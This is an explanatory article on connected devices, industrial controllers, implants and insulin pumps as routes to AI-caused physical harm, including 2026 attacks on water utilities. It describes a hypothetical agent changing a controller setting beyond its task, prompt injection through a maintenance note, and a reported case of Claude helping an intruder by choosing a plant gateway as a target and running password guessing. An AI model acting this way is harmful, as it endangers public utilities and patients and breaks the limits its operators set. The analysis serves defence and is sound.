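# Connected devices as a route for AI-caused harm: medical implants, power plants, vehicles and critical infrastructure

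## Connected devices that act on the physical world

A connected device is a physical object with a computer and a network or radio link that senses its surroundings or acts on them. Examples include a household thermostat controlled from a phone, an insulin pump that receives glucose readings by radio, a car that downloads new software overnight, and the controller that runs a pump in a waterworks. The whole class is also called the internet of things (IoT). Like an office computer, a connected device can lose or leak information when it goes wrong. It can also heat, pump, brake or inject, so a software fault or a false command can injure someone.

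Much of this equipment originally had no outside connection. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how digital controls replaced mechanical ones in engines and rotating machines, and how cheap Ethernet, internet-protocol and wireless parts later replaced closed, specialised links. Owners could then see live production figures and make repairs remotely, but the machinery lost much of the isolation that had kept strangers away from it.

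What counts as a connected device is partly a matter of convention. NIST staff wrote in *IoT Definitions* (2023), "There are many definitions for IoT, so we picked one and moved on." The definition they picked, which also appears in the US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, requires a device to have at least one sensor or actuator that interacts directly with the physical world and at least one network interface, such as Ethernet, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It does not require an internet connection, so a pump with only a short-range radio qualifies, even though an attacker on another continent cannot send it anything directly.

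### From the sensor to the maker's server

A thermostat illustrates the parts of a connected device. Its sensor converts the room's temperature into a number. A small processor uses that number to calculate whether the room needs heat. An actuator, in this case an electrical switch, turns the boiler on or off. A Wi-Fi radio links the processor to the home network.

The processor runs firmware, the software built into the device. NIST's glossary defines *firmware* as programs and data stored in hardware so that they cannot change while the programs run. Usually only the maker can replace them, by issuing an update. If the maker goes out of business or loses interest, any faults in the firmware remain.

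A connected device is only part of what the customer buys. In *IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government*, a NIST draft, Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2026) distinguish the device from the wider product, which may also include a hub in the building, a phone app and a backend, meaning a remote server that stores or processes the device's data. When an owner turns up the heating from a train, the command often travels from the phone to the manufacturer's server and then to the thermostat. Fagan and colleagues give the example of a voice-activated printer that sends recordings to a remote server for processing. Some of the data of the organisation that owns the printer, and possibly some control over the printer, are then outside the organisation's own network.

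Each of these parts adds to the attack surface, which NIST defines as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the thermostat, these points are the Wi-Fi link, the app, the server, the update channel, the buttons on the casing and the sensor. An attacker can use the sensor to switch off the heating, without changing any code, by holding a warm lamp under the thermostat.

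A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The term is narrower than "attack surface", which includes an app's login page even if the page works perfectly. A login page that accepts any password has a vulnerability, as does a device with an unchanged factory password.

### The control loop

A thermostat runs a control loop, a repeated cycle in which a controller measures a process, compares it with a target and corrects it. If the target, or set point, is 20°C, the controller might turn the boiler on when the reading falls to 19.5°C and off when it reaches 20.5°C. The room warms or cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle begins again.

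Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the result of each action feeds back into the next decision. A heating timer that runs from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature, is an open loop. In manual mode, a person makes every adjustment.

A closed loop corrects disturbances, including a single false command. If an intruder switches the boiler on once, the room warms to 20.5°C and the controller switches the boiler off again. To overheat the room, the intruder has to make a more lasting change to the set point, the rule or the reading. If the reading is stuck at 15°C, the controller keeps the boiler running, as it was designed to do when the room is cold.

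The programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial counterpart of the thermostat. It is a rugged computer that sets pumps, valves or motors. In *PLCBench*, a study of AI agents and industrial controllers, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its work as a repeated scan. The PLC reads its sensors, evaluates its control logic using stored values and the operators' settings, sends new commands to the actuators, and starts over. According to Stouffer and colleagues, industrial loops take from milliseconds to minutes per cycle.

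Many PLCs use a finer rule than on and off. It goes by the name of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and it computes the correction from the error, meaning the gap between the set point and the reading:

correction = a × (error now) + b × (error accumulated so far) + c × (rate at which the error is changing)

The first term responds to the current gap, the second removes a small gap that persists, and the third damps the response before it overshoots. The controller stores the weights a, b and c as numbers in its memory, along with the set point. Badly chosen weights can make a process swing back and forth even when the set point is right.

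A plant has many such loops, and some of them supply the set points for others. Operators monitor the plant on screens, using supervisory software that collects readings and sends out new targets. Equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines, railways and power grids, is usually supervised through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Stouffer and colleagues describe one layout in which the control centre requests data from its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. Operators therefore see the process after a short delay and only through the data the network delivers.

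### How plant equipment differs from office computers

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. It is used in factories and power stations, and also in lifts, door locks, fire systems and railway signals. The comparison between OT and office information technology (IT) in this table comes from Stouffer and colleagues.

| | Office IT | OT |
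| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical life of a component | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
| Restarting a machine | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable while the process runs |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | After tests by vendor and owner, in an outage planned days or weeks ahead |
| Main risk | Delay to the business | Loss of life, equipment or production; environmental damage |
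| Order of priorities | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality |

Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or software, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. The handbook's order of priority for OT varies slightly, since its summary puts integrity before availability, but confidentiality comes last in both versions. A stranger who only reads the water level in a tank does little damage, but a controller that stops responding may leave a pump running.

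Much of the risk comes from the age of these systems. They can stay in service for more than 20 years, so some run software that the vendor no longer supports. Old controllers may lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and may not have enough memory to add them. Antivirus software may not exist for a programmable logic controller (PLC). A device can therefore stay in use for years after a vulnerability in it becomes public, and the owner's best option may be to put a filter in front of it that inspects incoming traffic. Segmentation offers protection on a larger scale by dividing a network so that a break-in in one part does not give access to another.

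Safety also rules out some security measures that work well in an office. Stouffer and colleagues write, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, a screen that locks after three wrong passwords protects a payroll system, but in a control room during an emergency, the same lock could keep an operator from shutting a valve.

Like the operational technology (OT) in industrial plants, pacemakers and family cars stay in use for years, cannot be switched off at an arbitrary moment, and can kill if they fail. What industrial engineers have learned about OT therefore largely applies to them too.

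### Three cases that involve AI

Much of the present concern is about AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) that has access to tools and pursues a goal over many steps. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the model selects one action at each turn, such as running a short program. Separate software checks the action, carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can try another approach when one fails.

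The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use "agent" more broadly. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies the term to any software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. A self-learning pump scheduler with no language model could qualify.

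A town's water tank might have a programmable logic controller (PLC) that starts the pump when the water falls to a low mark and stops it when the water reaches a high one. AI could contribute to an overflow in three different ways.

In the first case, a person intends the harm and uses AI to help cause it. Someone who wants the tank to overflow has a model explain the equipment, write the code or, as an agent, carry out the attack. All the ordinary defences against intruders apply. The company that runs the model may also refuse the request or notice the misuse, but that protection is lost if the attacker uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

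In the second case, an agent acts outside its instructions. The water company asks an agent to list the machines on its office network. The agent finds a path to the PLC and, to identify it, sends a message that changes a setting. Nobody intended the change, so the threat of prosecution would not have prevented it. The agent may even have valid passwords. It would have helped to give the agent narrow permissions, block any path from the office network to the PLC, and keep logs that distinguish the agent's actions from those of staff.

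In the third case, the company has authorised an AI system to run the pump, perhaps to buy electricity when it is cheap, and the system makes a mistake or is deceived. A level sensor might stick, or the town's habits might change so that a model trained on last year's demand becomes less accurate, a problem known as drift. In a prompt injection, someone plants a sentence in a maintenance note and the system follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection involves an attacker, but the command still comes from a system authorised to send it, so a password check will let it through.

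Protection in this third case has to come from limits on what the AI may do. CISA and its partners recommend a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

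### Five links from a message to an injury

Whichever way the AI comes in, a harmful command has to pass through the same sequence.

1. It must reach the device, over the internet, an office network, a radio link or the maker's server.
2. The device must accept it. On an old controller without passwords, a message in the right format may be enough, but the format varies. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the same pump command may be a named item on one PLC and a numbered memory location on another.
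3. It must change something that matters. A PLC can accept a new value that has no bearing on the process, that its own logic soon overwrites, or that is too weak to keep the process in a dangerous state.
4. The change must overcome the safeguards. These include alarms, alert operators and mechanical limits, and in hazardous plants a safety system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is passed.
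5. It must cause harm. An overflow into a drain wastes water, while the same overflow into a room full of electrical equipment may cut off the town's supply.

Claims about hacked infrastructure often blur the steps between breaking into a system and causing physical harm. Access to a waterworks is serious, but an attacker would have to do more to cause a flood. Zhou and colleagues object to security tests that stop once the tester has broken the software or the controller has accepted a value, because such tests can misstate the physical risk.

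Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of passing each of the five links after passing the one before. The chance of passing all five is then 1 in 32, or about 3%. AI could raise the odds at a particular link, for example by supplying knowledge of an unfamiliar controller. It could also reduce the effort each attempt takes, so that an attacker could try more often. Twenty independent attempts at these odds would give about a 47% chance that at least one succeeds.

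Real attempts are not independent, though. An attacker with thousands of possible targets can keep trying until one device is reachable and accepts the message, so the number of devices helps most at the first two links. It helps less at the fourth, because a relief valve that worked yesterday will probably work today, and a failed attempt may have alerted the operators.

The three cases also start at different points in the chain. An outside attacker starts before the first link. An agent that a company has let onto its own network may already be past that link. An AI system with authority over the pump has passed the first two links before anything goes wrong. If each remaining link again has even odds, the system's first seriously wrong command would have a 1 in 8 chance of causing harm.

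## How attackers find and reach devices, with and without AI

To operate a pump from another country, an attacker has to find a controller that responds and then get it to accept a message. Both steps required little ingenuity in the 2026 attacks on American water systems, because the attackers targeted controllers that anyone could reach over the public internet. AI use is documented in two related cases, an intrusion at a Mexican water utility and a set of scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. US agencies and industrial security firms describe AI's contribution quite differently.

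### Routes to a controller

The most direct way to reach a device is through a public internet address, which lets anyone send it a message. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type (IPv4), so a scanning program can try them all. Commercial search services do this continuously and index the devices that respond, often with their make and model. An attacker who wants a particular controller can look it up there. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the US National Security Agency and four other agencies reported attackers using such services to find controllers and pick out those with outdated software.

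Water utilities connect their equipment so that it can be monitored and diagnosed remotely. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs. A scholar of cyber conflict explained in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* that a remote link lets one employee watch a distant tank, receive an alarm after hours or have a vendor diagnose a fault without a site visit.

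The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked about entry points in its 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in, up from 33% in 2025. Supply chain compromise rose from 21% to 30%, and removable media, such as USB drives and engineers' laptops, from 15% to 24%. Help Net Security called internet exposure the fastest-growing route, which is correct in percentage points, but removable media grew most relative to its 2025 figure, by 60%. The survey measures what respondents reported, not the number of break-ins.

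Attackers can also take a longer route through office IT. Managers want production figures, so many plants have a gateway, a server that sends readings from the plant network to the office network and sometimes passes commands back. An intruder who gets into the office network, perhaps with a stolen password, can look for that gateway. Segmentation is supposed to stop the intruder there. The Mexican intrusion followed this route.

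Suppliers give attackers a third way in. The integrator, the firm that installed and programmed a controller, often keeps a remote connection for maintenance. The NSA and its partners warned that the owner may not realise that this leaves the equipment exposed. Even a plant with no outside connection lets in people with laptops and USB drives, which carry software patches and project files. Help Net Security noted that staff often approve after-hours remote access by telephone once they recognise the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at site personnel. Voice cloning is one of the few methods in this list where AI changes how attackers get in, because it defeats a check that used to work reasonably well.

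Attackers could potentially reach the most devices through the maker's own server. A home router blocks most uninvited traffic, but a smart thermostat keeps a connection open to its maker's server so that it can receive commands. Whoever controls the server could therefore command many customers' thermostats at once, and each thermostat would accept the command as genuine. US agencies did not describe this route in their advisories on the 2026 controller attacks, but attackers do break into makers' networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that in March a group called Handala disrupted the IT systems of Stryker, a medical equipment maker, for two to three weeks. The article mentions no effect on devices already in use.

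AI services are adding a similar path into plants. In the SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, found that no single party documents whether the combined setup can send commands, because the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply a part.

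### Why weak devices stay reachable

Default passwords are the simplest weakness. A maker may ship every unit of a model with the same password, or with none, and leave the customer to set one. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began attacking controllers made by the Israeli firm Unitronics. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a report by US agencies, found that the controllers were on the public internet with default passwords. The group compromised at least 75 of them. It didn't need AI, and neither did Mirai, the 2016 malware that took over cameras and routers by trying default passwords.

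Stronger passwords do not protect old controllers that accept commands without a password. Their protocols, or message formats, date from when only equipment on the same cable could send them messages. An attacker can obtain the manufacturer's programming software, which plant engineers also use, and send messages in the right format. The resulting traffic may look like routine maintenance, which makes it hard for defenders to detect.

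Old firmware can leave devices exposed for a long time. On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers turned up the temperature in supermarket refrigeration units, mostly in France. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* reports that the attacks hit as many as 700 sites, spoiling food and in some cases causing fires. A second wave on 1 and 2 November affected retailers in at least 12 European countries. The affected controllers, made by Danfoss, were either older models that no longer received security updates or newer ones whose owners had not installed the latest firmware. On 20 November, Danfoss confirmed another serious flaw, which an attacker could use without logging in, and said that a later software version would fix it. Until that version arrived, even owners with the latest firmware could only restrict who could reach the controller.

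An organisation may also have connected devices that nobody there knows about. Contractors fit cellular modems to pumps and tanks in the field and sometimes don't document them, according to findings from the security vendor Securin reported in TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*. An inventory of the office network will not show these modems. The service provider that depends on them may also be unaware of current attacks, as the FBI and its partners pointed out in the advisory discussed below.

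Tenable, another security vendor, told Help Net Security that small utilities typically lack dedicated OT security staff and have tight budgets (*Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*, 2026). Some run plant equipment through consumer remote-access programs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require basic cybersecurity measures of water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, 2026).

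### What a count of exposed controllers measures

Securin found 791 Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 controllers accessible online on 17 November 2026. TechRadar reported this alongside a finding from Forescout, also a security vendor, that seven in ten exposed units were on mobile networks. Securin's count covers only this model, so it doesn't measure the total number of exposed industrial devices.

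Internet scans can overcount exposed devices. Researchers put decoys called honeypots online, which imitate controllers to record attacks, and a scanner may count them as real devices. Duplicates are likely on mobile networks, where a modem can receive a new address each time it reconnects. A month-long survey could count one pump station four times if its modem changed address every week. A one-day snapshot reduces duplicates but does not remove decoys.

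The count can also be too low. The scan misses controllers that are offline at the time, and those whose modems ignore its test message but would pass on a different one. Several controllers can also share one address and may be counted as one. Reaching a controller is only the first step toward causing physical harm. The 791 might include one controller for a town's main pumps and another on a training bench, and the scan would count them equally.

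Counts of exposed devices are more useful for tracking change, as long as the counting method stays the same. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France fell by 71% after the October attack. If that is roughly right, owners could remove most of those connections or replace them with something safer once they knew about them.

### Rockwell controllers, from March 2026

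The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By March, attackers were disrupting programmable logic controllers at American water, energy and local government sites. Six US agencies issued a joint warning on 7 April, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026), and expanded it on 22 July. The April version covered controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The July version added Schneider Electric and Siemens, and the agencies thought other makes were probably at risk too.

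The agencies described a fairly simple method. Working from rented servers abroad, the attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to exposed and misconfigured PLCs. They copied the project file, which holds a controller's logic and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the logic and changed the values on operators' screens. The agencies called the targeting opportunistic and said they were not announcing a new vulnerability in the products.

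At one site, the FBI found that the attackers had loaded a project file that preserved the logic for running later parts of the process but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Elsewhere, the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to the operators. The attackers had gone beyond breaking in and had begun to remove safeguards, at least those programmed into the controllers. The agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no injuries or destroyed equipment.

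The agencies blamed a group of Iranian-affiliated hackers and compared the campaign with the CyberAv3ngers attacks of 2023. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, identified the group as CyberAv3ngers in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of that research, the group spent 18 months building up and rotating a set of rented servers with commercial engineering software on them. The FBI's list of internet addresses associated with the attackers goes back to January 2025. The war may have caused the attacks to escalate, as the agencies believed, but the preparation began more than a year earlier.

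The FBI advisory does not mention AI. Unit 42 concluded that the attackers probably connected with standard engineering software, and they needed no custom malware. This campaign has the best official evidence of altered plant logic, and the published accounts describe exposed controllers, ordinary software and long preparation.

### The Minnesota water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Four cities described the attack publicly. The details in the table come from The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's report of 31 July and Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

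| City | What the attack affected | What happened to the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braham | The water plant went offline; staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes | The water tower kept supplying residents; the city asked them to use less water for a few hours |
| Plymouth | Controllers went offline, and two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations had communication problems | Staff operated the equipment manually; the water supply continued |
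| South St. Paul | Automated utility controls | Service continued |
| Maple Plain | Automated utility controls; the city declared a local emergency | Service continued |

Reports have since used the number 30 to mean different things. Minnesota IT Services, the state agency that led the response, defined an "impacted" system as one where investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, and said this did not always mean a disruption of water service. Homeland Security News Wire wrote that hackers tried to break into at least 30 systems, while TechRadar wrote that more than 30 lost control of equipment. The state's definition is the safest to use because, in its July statement, the agency was still working out how many of the systems had suffered operational disruption.

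By 2 August at least seven states had reported attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), and TechRadar later put the number at 12 or more. Sabin reported that in some towns the attackers affected water pressure and officials advised people to boil water. This advice is a normal precaution, because a loss of pressure can let contaminants into the pipes, and does not by itself mean that the water was unsafe.

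The attacker's identity is less certain than much of the coverage suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US intelligence agencies assessed in late July that Iran was probably responsible, but had not reached a definitive conclusion. Minnesota officials had not identified an attacker by then, and neither they nor federal officials had publicly linked the attack to the Rockwell campaign. Among outside analysts, Joe Slowik of Dataminr, a commercial intelligence firm, attributed the events to the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command, while Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers because of the timing and the choice of small utilities.

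In November the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in written testimony that Iranian state groups and pro-Iranian criminals had attacked American infrastructure, including water and energy. He added that past Iranian attacks had been local and had caused minimal damage to poorly protected sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The testimony is evidence of a general Iranian campaign, but weaker evidence about any one plant in Minnesota.

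The method of entry is also only partly public. Minnesota IT Services said the incidents had similar methods of access but withheld the details. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, saw the same pattern as in March: small utilities, controllers on the internet and default passwords. "It's very low-hanging fruit," he told the Inquirer. Three days after the attack ended, CISA urged water utilities to disconnect their PLCs from the internet and change default passwords.

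### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

The official account first included AI on 19 August, in an advisory on Siemens controllers from the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA. The agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting several families of Siemens PLC, including models built for safety functions. The scripts used public information about the controllers and freely available software libraries, and the attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

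The scripts could read and write a controller's memory, settings and control logic. The attackers had also read and written stored values, which the agencies thought might be reconnaissance, a test of their tools or preparation for a later attack. The agencies did not name a country or a group. Sabin reported that the same type of device had played a key role in the water attacks, but that does not establish that the same attackers were responsible.

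The agencies assessed that the activity was probably persistent reconnaissance and capability development, meant to prepare for disruption. They said access to the controllers could lead to harms such as damaged equipment and safety incidents, but confirmed no case in which it had. On the evidence they published, the Siemens activity did not go as far as what the FBI had already found in the Rockwell campaign. It may matter more for future attacks, because an attacker who can already write to a controller and has spent months learning what its stored values mean will be better placed to choose a harmful one.

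The advisory also contains the strongest official statement about AI's contribution. The agencies wrote that using AI to generate such scripts "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time attackers need and helps them adapt to defences. Their advice still deals mainly with familiar weaknesses and includes taking the controllers off the internet.

### The Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of materials from the break-ins, and Gambit later asked Dragos to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what a model did during that attack, based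 on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

The attacker used two commercial products. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped plan the intrusion, wrote the tools and did most of the technical work. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish.

The attacker gained access to the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude came across a server that hosted an industrial gateway and a platform for supervising plant equipment. Its instructions contained no industrial context, but it identified the gateway and judged it a valuable target because the plant's control systems probably lay behind it.

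The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude researched the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of factory passwords and passwords tailored to the utility, and ran a large automated series of login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the utility's OT.

If the utility had left the factory password in place, Claude's list might well have contained it, which would have let the attacker into a system with monitoring and control functions. The recovered material doesn't show what would have happened next. The attacker might have ignored the gateway, since the rest of the campaign was about stealing data, or might have broken something while exploring.

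The speed of the work is easier to document. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the script that the attacker used as the main framework after breaking in, and revised it as parts failed. The script had 49 modules for jobs such as mapping the network and collecting passwords. A separate system for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a polished one within two days. Dragos estimated that AI had reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. There was no comparable attacker working without AI to check this expert estimate against, but the sequence of versions does show rapid revision.

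A person used AI to carry out this attack, and no agent had escaped its instructions. However, Claude proposed the plant gateway as a valuable target that the attacker had apparently not thought of. Both models were commercial services whose makers could in principle have intervened, but the attacker got months of useful work out of the campaign.

### How investigators tell that AI was used

The evidence from the Mexican case is unusually good because investigators recovered the attacker's working materials. Dragos could trace how the tools changed from version to version and describe what each model was used for. A finished script found on a victim's machine would reveal much less. Its style might suggest that a language model wrote it, but people copy AI-written code, and models produce code that resembles human code. Records of the attacker's exchanges with the model are better evidence,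 but normally only the attacker or the model's provider has them.

In their August advisory, by contrast, the NSA and its partners called the Siemens scripts AI-generated without explaining how they knew. They may have intelligence they cannot publish, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust and cannot tell whether AI wrote entire working tools or helped a competent programmer with parts of them.

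Surveys are even weaker evidence on this point. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents had seen malware that adapted to avoid detection, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed devices. A plant operator who sees a scan can observe its speed and reach but not whether a model directed it. Hoffman concluded that AI-enabled scanning had ended the protection that obscure devices once had. That may be right, but attackers automated their scanning long before language models existed, and public indexes of exposed devices had already made obscurity a poor defence.

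The same uncertainty applies when reports don't mention AI. The Rockwell attackers might have asked a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar project file, and the controller would hold no trace of the conversation. The FBI did not mention AI in that campaign, so there is no public evidence that the attackers used it, but this does not show that they worked without it.

### Skill, speed and new techniques

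Dragos wrote that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems and OT for operational technology). It also wrote that it had not seen autonomous AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure in real attacks, and that public discussion had sometimes amplified fear and hype. In its view, AI had made OT more visible to intruders already inside an office network. This is mostly compatible with the agencies' claim about skill and time, because an old technique can still be new to the person using it.

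Dragos' findings support the agencies. The Mexican attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but Claude supplied enough of it to identify the gateway within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security vendor, told Sabin that attackers used to buy the device or study its technical manuals. If a model can do that reading, more people can attempt an attack, even if they use only well-documented methods.

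The two accounts differ on how far this help extends. The agencies described working exploitation scripts for industrial controllers, which is specialised work. Dragos had evidence of fast, competent hacking of an office network, followed by a correct guess about what a server was for. Recognising a gateway takes far less expertise than knowing which value to change behind it. The August advisory suggests that attackers have since started doing this specialised work, or are trying to, but the agencies published too little to judge how well the scripts work against a running plant.

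The agencies had reason to stress the threat because they wanted thousands of owners to act quickly. Dragos did too, since it sells monitoring for industrial networks, and its advice that prevention alone is no longer enough favours such products. Neither fact makes the evidence wrong. Rahul Powar, the chief executive of another vendor, Red Sift, went much further than either. Responding to the Mexican case in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, he said that AI tools lower the barrier to entry "almost to zero". This seems too strong, given that the attack failed at a password prompt.

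On present evidence, AI has helped attackers most when they lacked the knowledge or time to make sense of an unfamiliar network, and probably also to write tools for another maker's controllers. It helps much less against a programmable logic controller (PLC) that is on the public internet and still has its factory password, because an attacker with the maker's software can already get in.

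## Insulin pumps, pacemakers and hospital equipment

Unlike the Rockwell controllers that attackers disrupted in 2026, a pacemaker has no public internet address. To send it a false command, an attacker normally has to stand near the patient or take over equipment that is already nearby. This keeps the number of possible attackers small, and nobody has publicly documented a deliberate attack on an implant that hurt a patient. Hospital networks are much easier to reach from a distance, and patients have died during attacks on them.

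### The links to a heart implant

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or irregularly. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) can also deliver a strong shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. Doctors have to adjust both devices after surgery, and a radio link lets them do this without another operation. They also use the link to check the battery and read the implant's record of the heartbeat.

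| Link | Usual range | What someone can read | What someone can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic programmer, with a wand held over the implant | A few centimetres | Patient details, settings, heart recordings | Pacing, shocks and, on some models, firmware |
| Clinic programmer, by the longer-range radio in newer implants | A few metres | The same | Mostly the same |
| Bedside monitor or phone app | The same room | Heart recordings, battery level, alerts | Normally nothing about the treatment |
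| Maker's server | Anywhere with an internet connection | Data from many patients' monitors | Normally nothing in the implant, sometimes the monitor's own software |

These ranges apply to ordinary equipment, and a stronger transmitter may reach further.

Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested the radio link of an implantable defibrillator model that went on sale in the United States in 2003. They worked out part of its radio protocol in the laboratory, then sent it their own messages from a few centimetres away. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) reports that the team obtained the serial number and the patient's name and diagnosis, turned off the device's therapies, and induced fibrillation, the chaotic heart rhythm that a defibrillator is meant to stop. The device can induce fibrillation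 so that doctors can check that its shock works.

The experiment involved no patient, and decoding the protocol took specialist skill. A language model might now speed up the decoding, but an attacker would still need to get within a few centimetres of a patient's chest.

An attacker could use a bedside monitor to reach an implant without being near the patient, because the monitor is within radio range of the implant all night and connects to outside networks. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned of vulnerabilities in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical and in Merlin@home, the company's bedside transmitter. The FDA was concerned that someone could alter a transmitter and use it to send commands to the implant. As recently as May 2026, CISA (2026) updated two advisories on Medtronic's MyCareLink bedside monitors, one of which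 dates from 2018.

The remaining link is the maker's server. Between 13 and 19 April 2026, an intruder had access to corporate systems at Medtronic, which makes pacemakers, defibrillators and insulin pumps. Hughes's *Medtronic notifies impacted patients of data breach tied to April hack* reports that the breach affected more than 297,000 people in Texas alone and that the stolen data may have included health information and Social Security numbers. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed nine million records, a figure Medtronic has not confirmed. The company reported no effect on its devices and, according to IDM's *Medical Device Giant Medtronic Hit by Data Breach*, told customers that its office networks are physically and logically separate from those that support its products. If so, the separation kept the intruder out of the product networks, but the only public evidence for this is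 Medtronic's own statement.

Medtronic was one of many medical-device companies hit by cyberattacks. The Thai business outlet Post Today (2026) counted at least ten by early September 2026, with IT outages, leaked health data and some disruption to treatment.

### Insulin pumps and their dose limits

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to bring down their blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose climb over hours and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may lose consciousness or die.

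An automated insulin pump runs a control loop, like a thermostat. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every few minutes, and sends the reading over a radio link with a range of several metres. The pump, or a phone app, then adjusts the flow of insulin. The user normally still enters meals by hand. Many systems also send readings through the phone to the maker's server so that relatives or a clinic can see them.

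Someone who can imitate the glucose sensor can make an insulin pump give a wrong dose without changing its settings, because a falsely high reading leads the pump to give more insulin. On models that accept remote dosing commands, someone who can imitate the phone or remote control may be able to order a dose directly. An intruder on the server could read many users' histories, and the risk to treatment depends on whether the maker lets the server send commands or software back.

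The loop also has a weakness that a thermostat lacks, because a pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove it, and a dose keeps working for several hours. Pumps therefore limit the size of a single dose and the rate of background delivery. Automated systems usually set a tighter limit on what the software can give without the user's approval, account for insulin that is still active, and stop delivery when they predict low blood sugar.

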